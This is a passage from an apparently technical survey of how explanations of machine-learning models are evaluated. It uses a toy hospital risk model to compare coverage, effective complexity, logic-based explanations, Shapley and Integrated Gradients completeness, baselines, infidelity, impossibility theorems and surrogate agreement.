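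| "Has both fever and low oxygen" | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Dropping age and merging the other two findings into one yes/no feature loses no information about the label. That merged feature is the broadest description that still determines every label. Fever alone and age alone are equally broad by this measure, but age is useless for predicting the label, so I(X, Z) has to be considered together with I(Z, Y).

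Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried the measure on the Avila dataset, which has ten measurements of the writing of 12 copyists who worked on a twelfth-century Bible. They trained a decision tree to identify the copyist and limited it to five levels so that they could read its true rules. The tree was right only 60% of the time. They then used LIME to explain why the tree had wrongly attributed one test sample to copyist 7. They ran LIME on the original features, on a version with three randomly chosen features overwritten with a meaningless value, and on a version with each feature's values grouped into ranges. The fit score, R², measures how closely LIME's simple model reproduces the tree's probabilities around the sample, and a score of 1 is a perfect fit.

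| Features given to LIME | I(X, Z) | I(Z, Y) | Fit (R²) | Explanation compared with the tree's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 | right features, right direction |
| Three overwritten at random | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | wrong, above all in direction |
| Grouped into ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 | closer than the random version |

The random version fit best by a wide margin but gave the worst explanation. One of the overwritten features was the distance between columns, which the tree uses in both its rules for copyist 7. LIME then counted some evidence for the copyist as evidence against, or the reverse. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that nobody should rely completely on a local fit score. However, even the best of these scores is low, and the comparison uses only one sample from a weak model.

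Mutual information didn't identify the bad explanation either. The random version kept the most information about the output, while the grouped version kept the least but led to a better explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez admit that the values may not track how inaccurate an explanation is. Some of the difference must be estimation error, because overwriting features cannot raise the information about the output from 0.49 to 0.51. The fall in I(X, Z) from 8.80 to 3.70 is more troubling for a measure of breadth, because it means that destroying three features at random made the description broader by the formula, although nobody could learn anything more general from it.

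### How many features have to stay fixed

Feature attributions have no conditions for a case to satisfy, so coverage doesn't apply to them directly. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed effective complexity, which Zhou and colleagues later listed as a measure of breadth. To compute it, one ranks the features by the size of their scores, fixes the top k at the values they have in the case, lets the others vary, and measures the average error in the output:

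effective complexity = the smallest k for which the average error is below a chosen tolerance

For the patient with all three findings, the deletion scores rank fever and low oxygen above age. Fixing fever and low oxygen while age varies gives a risk of 0.80 or 0.90, an average error of 0.05 from the true 0.90. Fixing only fever gives an average error of 0.30. The effective complexity is therefore 2 with a tolerance of 0.10. It is 3 with a tolerance of 0.04 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.35, so comparisons between explainers have to use the same tolerance.

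A low effective complexity means that the case can change in many ways without much effect on the output, which is a kind of breadth. Unlike coverage, effective complexity also penalises a false ranking. If an attribution put age first, all three findings would have to be fixed at a tolerance of 0.10, because age provides so little information about the risk. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested the measure on a formula with six inputs, two of which had no effect. They found an effective complexity of 6 for random scores and of 3 or 4 for three methods based on gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input.

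They also tried these three methods on a news classifier, using an excerpt about mercenaries accused of plotting a coup. Integrated gradients needed to fix only six words, including "coup" and "equatorial guinea", while the other two methods needed 13 and 17. When the researchers replaced all the remaining words with random ones, the classifier kept its label 76% of the time for integrated gradients and 75% and 77% for the others, so fixing six words worked about as well as fixing 17. But about a quarter of the altered texts got a different label, so even the broadest explanation had many exceptions, and the test covered only one excerpt. Integrated gradients also found the right group of words, but its individual scores didn't match their importance well within that group.

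### Explanations with guaranteed precision

Logic-based methods avoid the trade-off between coverage and precision by proving that a rule has no exceptions. They translate the model into logical constraints and use a solver to find a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. Such a rule is always correct but often very narrow, because it fixes exact values. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) widens these values into ranges. In its example, a medical explanation that holds for heights from 175 to 185 cm and ages from 50 to 60 is more informative than one that holds only at 180 cm and 56 years.

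Widening one range as far as possible can leave no room to widen the others. One method therefore widens every range part of the way first, then extends each as far as the proof allows. Its dataset coverage, the number of cases in a dataset that fall inside an explanation's ranges, was measured on 12 datasets. Seven of them show the pattern, with averages per explanation at one setting of the method.

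| Dataset | Features | Cases | Covered, linear model | Covered, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 748 | 520.9 | 157.8 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 49.6 | 33.3 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 26.2 | 2.5 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The case being explained is always inside its own ranges, so a value of 1.0 means the explanation covers no other case. On the datasets with many features, the explanations are provably correct but almost useless for any other real patient or sample. Percentage improvements can hide how few cases an explanation covers. The largest average improvement that Rocha Filho and colleagues report is 72.6%, for the neural network on the glass data, where coverage rose from 1.46 to 2.52 of 214 cases.

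Because real cases can be too sparse to separate two methods, they also measured synthetic coverage. For each case, they made 100 artificial copies by shifting every feature at random within a limit, then counted how many copies stayed inside the ranges. With features scaled from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.1 for most datasets but 0.001 for the breast cancer and ionosphere data. They warn that too large a limit can leave no copies covered, and too small a limit can leave all of them covered. Synthetic coverage can show that one method gives wider ranges than another, but the percentage depends mostly on the chosen limit. In the breast cancer data, the copies are nearly identical to the original patient, so covering them is weak evidence that the ranges would cover other patients.

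Ranges also restrict an explanation to the shape of a box, with a separate lower and upper limit for each feature. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) drop this restriction, so their explanations can include relationships between features. They call the set of inputs that an explanation provably covers its "impact space", which at its smallest contains only the case being explained. Their explanations cover more inputs than those of earlier methods, but they are large, complex formulas that need further processing, such as visualisation, before people can understand them.

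### Explanations shared by many images

A single explanation may be narrow while a handful together cover nearly everything. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, explain groups of images that a model treats alike, such as all the ships it classifies correctly. Their explanations are small sets of concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest". They erase concepts from the model's internal representation of an image and look for minimal sets that are enough to keep the label, or whose removal changes it. They then compute three measures for the group:

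- Individual coverage is the share of images to which one explanation applies.
- Maximum coverage at K is the largest share that any K explanations cover between them.
- Generalizability at K compares the K most frequent explanations in two separate samples of the group, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either.

If two lists of five explanations share three, generalizability is 3/7, or 0.43. Two explanations that differ by one concept count as entirely different, which lowers the score for longer explanations.

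The method can produce thousands of explanations for a group, most of which apply to only a few images. But for each of the four groups in the main results, with at least one way of erasing concepts, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones, as with the hospital rules. The most frequent explanations mostly recurred across samples.

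When Canizales and colleagues mixed several groups of images, the coverage of individual explanations dropped sharply. They take this as a good sign that the explanations are specific, because an explanation of why the model recognises ships should not apply equally well to deer. High coverage in a mixed population can mean that an explanation is too vague to distinguish the groups.

Some of the broadest explanations were strange. The five with the highest coverage for satellite images of farmland included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The model may really rely on these associations, as the cancer model did on a hospital's name, or the method may have misidentified the concepts inside the model. High coverage doesn't show which is true. Canizales and colleagues suspect that differences in plausibility between models may come from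 the step that finds the concepts.

### What one explanation reveals about other inputs

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a limit on breadth: any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. It also proves that local explanations can be simpler because they need to be accurate only in one region. Rao measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs. The rule about fever and low oxygen is consistent with the theorem because it reproduces only the labels, and a program that produces those labels need not be longer than the rule. No general procedure can compute this length, so the theorem doesn't show how broad a short explanation of a given model can be.

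In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what a person can conclude about other cases from one explanation. They start with all the models the person considers possible, such as all decision trees. The model's output for one case rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for some random samples of other cases, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of outputs than the models left by the output alone. An explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but fails this test, because it rules out no further models.

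Their theorems show that the answer depends on how complex the model might be.

| Explanation of one case | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP scores | a tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit |
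| Anchor with precision of 100% | | the model is a tree, whatever its depth |
| Some counterfactual example | a tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit |
| The closest counterfactual example | | the model is a tree, whatever its depth |

Even an anchor with 95% precision and wide coverage doesn't determine the labels of any finite set of cases. The proof uses a tree deep enough to isolate those cases in tiny regions, where it can give them any labels and still satisfy the rule 95% of the time overall. An anchor with 100% precision allows no exceptions. The closest counterfactual example guarantees that every input nearer to the case shares its label, but in practice, programs search for a close one without proving that it is the closest. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors don't overlap.

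However, the theorems set a strict standard, because they only consider what a person can rule out with certainty. Someone who knows that a rule has 95% precision can still expect 95% of new random cases that satisfy it to get the same label, which is enough for many purposes. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions based on high probability to future work. The negative results also assume numerical features with a continuous distribution, so they don't apply to the hospital model. That model has only eight equally likely patients, so a precision of 50% for "high if fever" means that exactly two of the four feverish patients are "high".

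An explanation can count as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood of the case, as the logic-based explanations of the ionosphere data do. Günther and colleagues say that being informative is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful. They recommend also giving people information about the model's complexity or stability, such as the maximum depth of a tree, so that people know how far from the original case the explanation still holds.

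## Completeness of feature scores that sum to the prediction

For feature attributions, "completeness" has a narrow technical meaning: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. With f for the model, x for the case, x′ for the baseline and φ₁ to φ_d for the scores of the d features,

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is also called efficiency, summation to delta or local accuracy. It is much weaker than completeness as Markus and colleagues define it, which requires enough information to compute the output for any input.

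In the hospital model, a natural baseline for the patient with all three findings is a patient with none. The predicted risk is 0.90 for the first patient and 0.10 for the baseline, so complete scores must sum to the difference, 0.80. The deletion scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50 sum to 1.10, because the scores for fever and low oxygen each include the 0.30 that the two findings add jointly.

Gradients, by contrast, can miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for the change it caused. A complete method has to give it a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They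 think it matters most when people use the output as a number, for example to set an insurance premium. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness also gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

### Why Shapley values and Integrated Gradients add up

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a model, one starts at the baseline, switches the features to the patient's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders.

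Three findings can be added in six orders. Age adds 0.10 in all of them. Fever adds 0.20 in the three orders where it comes before low oxygen and 0.50 in the three where it comes after, so its score is the average, 0.35. Low oxygen's score is also 0.35. The scores sum to 0.80 because every order takes the prediction from 0.10 to 0.90, and averaging doesn't change the total.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and proved that only Shapley values combine completeness with two other properties, one of which is that a feature missing from the input gets no credit. The proof covers only attributions that add up feature by feature, so it doesn't show that they are the best kind of explanation.

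Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves all the features from the baseline to the case together, in a straight line, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The scores add up because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the accumulated rates of change along a path equal the total change. For the hospital model, the formula has to accept values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for fever, which no patient has. The gradient for fever is 0.20 at the start of the line and 0.50 at the end, and averages 0.35. Integrated Gradients therefore gives this patient the same scores as Shapley values.

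Integrated Gradients and Shapley values often disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the case has values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each input half, because the output only rises once both have changed. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one "seems somewhat subjective". They also object that Shapley values take too much computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be changed in far too many orders to try them all, whereas Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

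### A different baseline gives different scores

A complete attribution explains a difference between two outputs, so its scores depend on the baseline as much as on the case. These are the Shapley values of the same patient for four baselines:

| Baseline | Risk at baseline | Age | Fever | Low oxygen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Fever only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
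| Average over the eight kinds of patient | 0.425 | 0.05 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 0.475 |
| Fever and low oxygen | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Every row is complete. Fever scores zero in two of them because the baseline patient also has a fever, not because the model ignores it. In the last row, age gets all the credit, although it never changes a label. That row correctly explains why this patient's risk is higher than that of a younger patient with the same symptoms, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know why the patient is labelled "high".

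Averaging over many patients also requires choosing how to treat a feature as absent, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two common ways. The marginal version, which SHAP software often uses, fills in the absent feature with values from other patients, regardless of the features that are present. The conditional version uses only patients who share the present features. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. Suppose the hospital's records also include cough, which the model ignores and which occurs in exactly the same patients as fever. The marginal version gives cough a score of 0 and fever 0.21. The conditional version gives them 0.10 each, crediting cough even though the model ignores it, because knowing about either one reveals the other.

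The marginal version avoids this but evaluates the model on patients who cannot exist, such as one with a fever and no cough. Günther and colleagues show that if two features are always equal in the data, marginal SHAP scores can be completely uninformative about a model's outputs for real cases, even when the model is a simple step function. This is because functions with the same outputs for real cases can differ on impossible combinations, and those differences can produce any scores at all.

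The choice of baseline can have a large effect in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs, scoring how well the attributions ranked the pixels (higher is better). The score was 0.16 with a black image as the baseline, 0.27 with an image of average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's proposed method stayed between 0.31 and 0.35. Such tests need their own baseline to replace deleted pixels, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for linear models, this choice determines which attribution methods score best.

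A good test result doesn't settle which baseline to use, either. In *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical processes, switching between a zero baseline and an average one hardly changed the measured faithfulness for flow through porous material, but the maps of scores for one sample differed greatly. Both maps can be accurate because they show contributions relative to different baselines. A score of 0.35 for fever, for example, can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with the scores, and Sarpong and Commey include this in a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions.

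### Correct sums and wrong predictions

Suppose a doctor reads that fever contributes 0.35 and wants to know what would happen if the fever went away. The risk would fall by 0.50, from 0.90 to 0.40. The score is 0.15 too low because it averages fever's effect over the orders in which features can be added, and in half of those orders low oxygen is not yet present. This patient has low oxygen, so only the larger effect applies.

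Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this kind of check into a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every group S of n features,

the sum of the scores in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S removed)

To remove a feature is to set it to its baseline value. Completeness is the special case in which the group contains all the features. The hospital patient allows seven removals:

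| Findings removed | Fall in risk | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of deletion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fever | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Low oxygen | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Age, fever | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Age, low oxygen | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Fever, low oxygen | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

Shapley values satisfy sensitivity-3 but not sensitivity-1 or sensitivity-2, and deletion scores satisfy only sensitivity-1. No other scores could satisfy all three, because fever and low oxygen would need 0.50 each to match the effects of removing them one at a time. Those scores sum to 1.00, but removing both features lowers the risk by only 0.70. One number per feature cannot also represent the effects of features in combination. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they studied, including Integrated Gradients and deletion,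 satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of features of a given size and correlated the summed scores with the actual changes in output, then averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs per dataset. Deletion did best for small groups and got steadily worse as the groups grew, while Integrated Gradients was better at capturing the effect of many features together. On a shallow, almost linear network that classified film reviews, all the methods did equally well.

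Correlation is a lenient measure because errors of scale don't lower it. When the hospital patient's features are removed one at a time, the Shapley values are 0.10, 0.35 and 0.35, while the prediction actually falls by 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50. The correlation is 1, even though two of the three Shapley values are off by 0.15.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed alongside maximum sensitivity, uses squared errors instead:

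infidelity = the average of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over the changes I

Each I is a change to the input, and the evaluator chooses which changes to consider and how likely each one is. I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results. For yes/no findings, this is the sum of the scores of the removed findings. For a feature such as age in years, the score has to be an effect per year. A lower result is better. For removing fever alone, the Shapley values give (0.35 − 0.50)² = 0.0225.

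| Changes considered, equally likely | Infidelity of Shapley values | Infidelity of deletion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fever | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Removing each finding by itself | 0.0150 | 0 |
| Removing all three together | 0 | 0.0900 |
| All seven removals | 0.0129 | 0.0257 |

Which explanation is better depends on the changes made to the input. Yeh and colleagues proved this more generally by working out which scores minimise infidelity for different changes. If the only change is to remove every feature, any complete attribution is optimal. If the changes remove one feature at a time, deletion scores are optimal, and if the changes are vanishingly small, the gradient is optimal. Shapley values are optimal when groups of features are removed with a particular weighting. This weighting gives infinite weight to removing every feature, so the scores must sum exactly to the resulting change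 in the prediction.

Scores with the lowest possible infidelity can still be misleading. Over the seven equally likely removals, the best scores for the hospital patient are 0.1375 for age and 0.3875 each for fever and low oxygen, with an infidelity of 0.0080. These scores have lower infidelity than the Shapley values but overstate age, which adds exactly 0.10 for everyone. Minimizing infidelity spreads part of the error from the combined term onto age, which is not in that term. Infidelity can also rank explanations in the opposite order from other faithfulness measures, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

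Complete scores can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that risk = 0.10 + 0.30F + 0.30O − 0.40FO, perhaps because the combination leads to early treatment. A patient with both findings has a risk of 0.30, and the Shapley values are 0.10 each, which correctly sum to 0.20. But if the fever went away, the risk would rise to 0.40. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to game-theoretic scores, offers a principle called "counterfactuality" that rules this out. A score can be positive only if removing the feature lowers the output, negative only if removing it raises the output, and zero only if removing it changes nothing. This guarantee seems more useful than a correct total for advising a patient on a single change.

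### The impossibility theorems

The errors so far come from features that interact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that complete scores can also fail without any interaction. Its theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

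The theorems concern a person who uses the scores to answer a yes/no question about how the model behaves around a case, such as whether the predicted risk would fall if the patient's temperature fell by half a degree. The person has one success rate for models where the true answer is yes and another for models where it is no. Guessing gives rates that add up to 100%, whether the person always answers "yes" (100% and 0%) or flips a coin (50% and 50%). Under the theorems, no way of reading complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

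This requires a moderately rich class of models. Roughly, a model's behaviour near the case must not determine its behaviour farther away, so the class has to include curves that can bend a few times between the case and the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear regressions don't, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere.

The core of the argument fits in an example with one feature. Take a patient with a temperature of 39.0 °C, a baseline of 37.0 °C and three possible models:

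| Model | Risk at 37.0 °C | Risk at 38.5 °C | Risk at 39.0 °C | Complete score | If temperature falls by 0.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | risk falls |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | risk rises |
| R | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.20 | risk falls |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the risk at 39.0 minus the risk at 37.0. P and Q get the same score, so a person who sees only the score must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one. Flipping a coin doesn't help, because the chance of "yes" is still the same for both models. P and R behave alike around the patient but get scores with opposite signs, so the sign doesn't reveal the local effect either.

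The argument extends to many features if the method is linear, meaning that it scores a model's added terms separately and sums the results. Suppose the model adds a separate term for age to one of these curves. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give a feature a score of zero for any term that doesn't contain it, so temperature keeps the score it had on its own, however many such terms the model has. Günther and colleagues reach a similar result for models that are sums of one-feature curves. If the curves are decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP scores don't rule out any pattern of outputs on other cases. This holds even though such models should be the easiest kind to explain and SHAP recovers each feature's term exactly, as the term's value for the case minus its average.

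This version of the problem does not arise in the hospital model, because a yes/no finding has no values between the case and the baseline. If the model had no combined term, its Shapley values would predict the effect of every removal exactly.

A guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, so the theorems don't show how often people would go wrong with models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments with two practical tasks. One was recourse, which means advising people how to change a feature to get a better output. The other was checking whether a model responds to spurious features, which it should ignore, such as the hospital's name on a scan. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing. Evaluating the model many times on altered inputs could do better than many more complex attribution methods. This is unsurprising,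 because repeated evaluation directly tests the behaviour in question, but anyone who can run the model can do the same.

### What remains possible

Bilodeau and colleagues' main lesson is to define the task first. Someone who wants to know what the model would predict if the fever went away can enter the patient without a fever and read off 0.40. This single evaluation answers the question exactly, which the Shapley values don't do. Broader questions take more evaluations. Testing every combination of three findings takes eight, but testing every combination of 30 would take over a billion, so people would have to test only a sample and accept some uncertainty.

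Gradients also remain reliable for very small changes, because by definition they give the rate at which the output changes at the case. The theorems don't cover them, since they are linear but not complete. In the example, they would correctly distinguish P from Q. How far from the case they stay valid depends on how sharply the model can bend, which the gradient doesn't measure. A known limit on the model's complexity helps with both gradients and SHAP scores. Günther and colleagues found SHAP scores informative for trees of limited depth.

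SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, but the impossibility theorems limit what anyone can infer from the resulting scores. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the impossibility result, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, is therefore too strong. The 2026 theorem on collinear features is closer to that summary, and Caraker and colleagues describe the two results as complementary.

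Some researchers have responded by dropping completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and shows that requiring it without a baseline leads to a contradiction. The paper keeps only linearity. It starts from very simple models, which output 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, chooses attributions for those, and adds them up to explain more complicated models. The difficulty then lies in choosing attributions for the simple models, but that choice is explicit.

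Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, reply to the theorems more directly. Their method scores the internal parts of a language model to rank them by importance. It learns the ranking by repeatedly choosing how many parts to keep running normally, replacing the others' activity with their activity on a different input, and adjusting the scores to reduce the resulting error. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't have to sum to a particular total. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorems therefore don't apply, and that their method directly optimises the task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for. Both points seem right, but falling outside the theorems' scope doesn't guarantee that a method works, and the ranking is only as relevant as the error its users chose to minimise.

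Another option is to give explanations with guaranteed precision. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, look for the smallest rationale that provably fixes the label, whatever values the other features take within a set distance of the case. Interactions make this rationale harder to find. When a neural network adds up separate terms for single features, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues proved that if terms can combine even a small fixed number of features, the problem is as hard in the worst case as for unrestricted networks, where the number of checks can grow exponentially. They avoid this by requiring a stricter guarantee, which can make the rationale longer than necessary, or by allowing only a few overlapping interactions.

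A correct sum, then, certifies that the scores account for the whole gap between two outputs, for one case and one baseline. It doesn't certify that they divide the gap sensibly. Scores of 0.80 for age and zero for fever and low oxygen would be complete for the hospital patient and absurd. Even the Shapley values leave most of the model open. A second hospital could use the formula

risk = 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.35F + 0.35O

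which has no combined term. The patient with all three findings would again have a risk of 0.90, against a baseline of 0.10, and Shapley values of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.35. But an elderly patient with a fever and normal oxygen would have a risk of 0.55 instead of 0.40, and the second hospital would label that patient "high".

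## Completeness as the share of the model's behaviour recovered

In its wider sense, completeness is the share of the model's behaviour that someone could recover from the explanation. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether completeness helps people understand a system. Markus and colleagues took their definition from this study, which calls completeness "the whole truth" and soundness "nothing but the truth", and treats both as matters of degree. An explanation is less complete if it leaves out part of the system, and less sound if it replaces the system's real workings with something simpler.

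The researchers built a music recommender that worked in two stages. It first found 15 listeners with tastes similar to a participant's and collected artists from them, then chose songs by those artists with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said after each song why they thought the system had picked it.

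The least complete explanations showed five of the 15 similar listeners, while the most complete showed all 15, the system's confidence in each song, and a flow chart of the whole process. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real decision trees, while the less sound ones showed either a single tree trained to imitate the ensemble or a tree with only one feature. Each participant got a score from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones.

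| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | three of the four best scores, most trust |
| Medium | Medium | mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | scores among the worst |
| Low | High | second-best average score, least trust |

Kulesza and colleagues found that the two groups with high completeness named more features that the system used (5.5 per person against 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). High soundness showed no such benefit, and participants who saw the real trees expressed more than twice as many questions and doubts as the others. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to do best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people.

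The study was small, with four or five people per group, and its scoring favoured complete explanations because people earned points for naming facts about the system. The study also didn't fully separate the two qualities, because a tree with one feature both simplifies the ensemble and leaves out the other features.

People were poor at judging completeness. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had the full list of its inputs. They also gave soundness and completeness nearly the same ratings, even when one was high and the other low. Other researchers have therefore tried to compute completeness without asking readers.

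### Agreement between surrogate and model

The simplest measure is agreement, the percentage of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same output. Markus and colleagues use it to measure soundness, but it also measures the share of the model's outputs that a reader could recover from the surrogate.

Dembinsky and colleagues cite 34 publications that compare the outputs of surrogate and model, using this percentage or a related measure such as the average squared difference. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) describes some older work that compared only the accuracy of the two. This is a weaker test, because a model and a surrogate could each be right about six of eight patients but err on different ones, and so agree on only four.

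A rule that covers only some cases can be sound without being complete. The rule "high if fever and low oxygen" is right about both patients it applies to, but it doesn't cover the others, so someone who knows only that rule can recover just two of the eight labels.

The rule "high if fever", which agrees with the hospital model on 6 of 8 patients, sounds respectable until one compares it with a surrogate that labels nobody "high":

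| Surrogate | Agreement, all patients | Patients the model labels "high" | Patients it labels "not high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High if fever | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| Never high | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| High if fever and low oxygen | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reporting agreement separately for each label, which Dembinsky and colleagues describe for unbalanced data, exposes the empty surrogate. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, instead compares the surrogate with an explicit reference:

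skill = 1 − (the surrogate's average squared difference from the model / the reference's average squared difference from the model)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the reference. With the labels written as 1 and 0 and "never high" as the reference, the fever rule has a skill of 0. It does better on the scores, where a surrogate that gives every patient with fever a risk of 0.60 and everyone else 0.25 has a skill of 0.44 compared with giving everyone the average of 0.425.

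Agreement also depends on where one tests it. Burger trained a neural network on artificial data with two features and explained it at 50 points where it was almost undecided between two classes. Each surrogate was a logistic regression fitted to randomly altered copies of one point. The average squared difference from the network was 0.054 over all the copies but 0.109 close to the point being explained, and the skill fell from 0.74 to 0.26. With the spread Burger used, only about 4% of the copies fall that close, so they hardly affect the overall figures. Points on the border between classes are a hard test, but people are likely to want explanations there.

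Even high agreement can miss what matters most about a model. The best surrogate for the hospital scores that only adds up separate effects is

risk = 0.025 + 0.10A + 0.35F + 0.35O

It reproduces all eight labels and 92% of the variation in the scores. The missing 8% is the combined effect of fever and low oxygen, the only part of the model that isn't a simple sum. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar problem in trained networks. Surrogates that closely matched a network could still lack its accuracy advantage over simpler models, and several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Such surrogates can still describe the network's typical outputs well, but they are poor evidence of why it predicts well.

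Two models can also give similar answers for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can study an open language model in place of a closed one. The same test applies here, although the open model is neither simpler than the closed one nor built to imitate it. They compared eleven models in pairs, using yes/no questions about short passages. For each pair, they correlated the models' confidence in "yes", then the changes in that confidence after deleting one sentence at a time. The median squared correlation was 0.72 for confidence and 0.45 for the changes in confidence.

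Part of the 0.72 comes from the models choosing the same answer. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 overall, but when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, it was only 0.42 for "true" and 0.35 for "false". "Never high" reached 75% because of the same weakness.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness of rationales

A rationale names some features as the reasons for an output but doesn't say how to compute anything from them, so nobody can check its agreement with the model directly. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, run the model on parts of the input instead. With f(x) for the model's confidence in its original prediction,

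sufficiency = f(x) − f(the rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the rationale)

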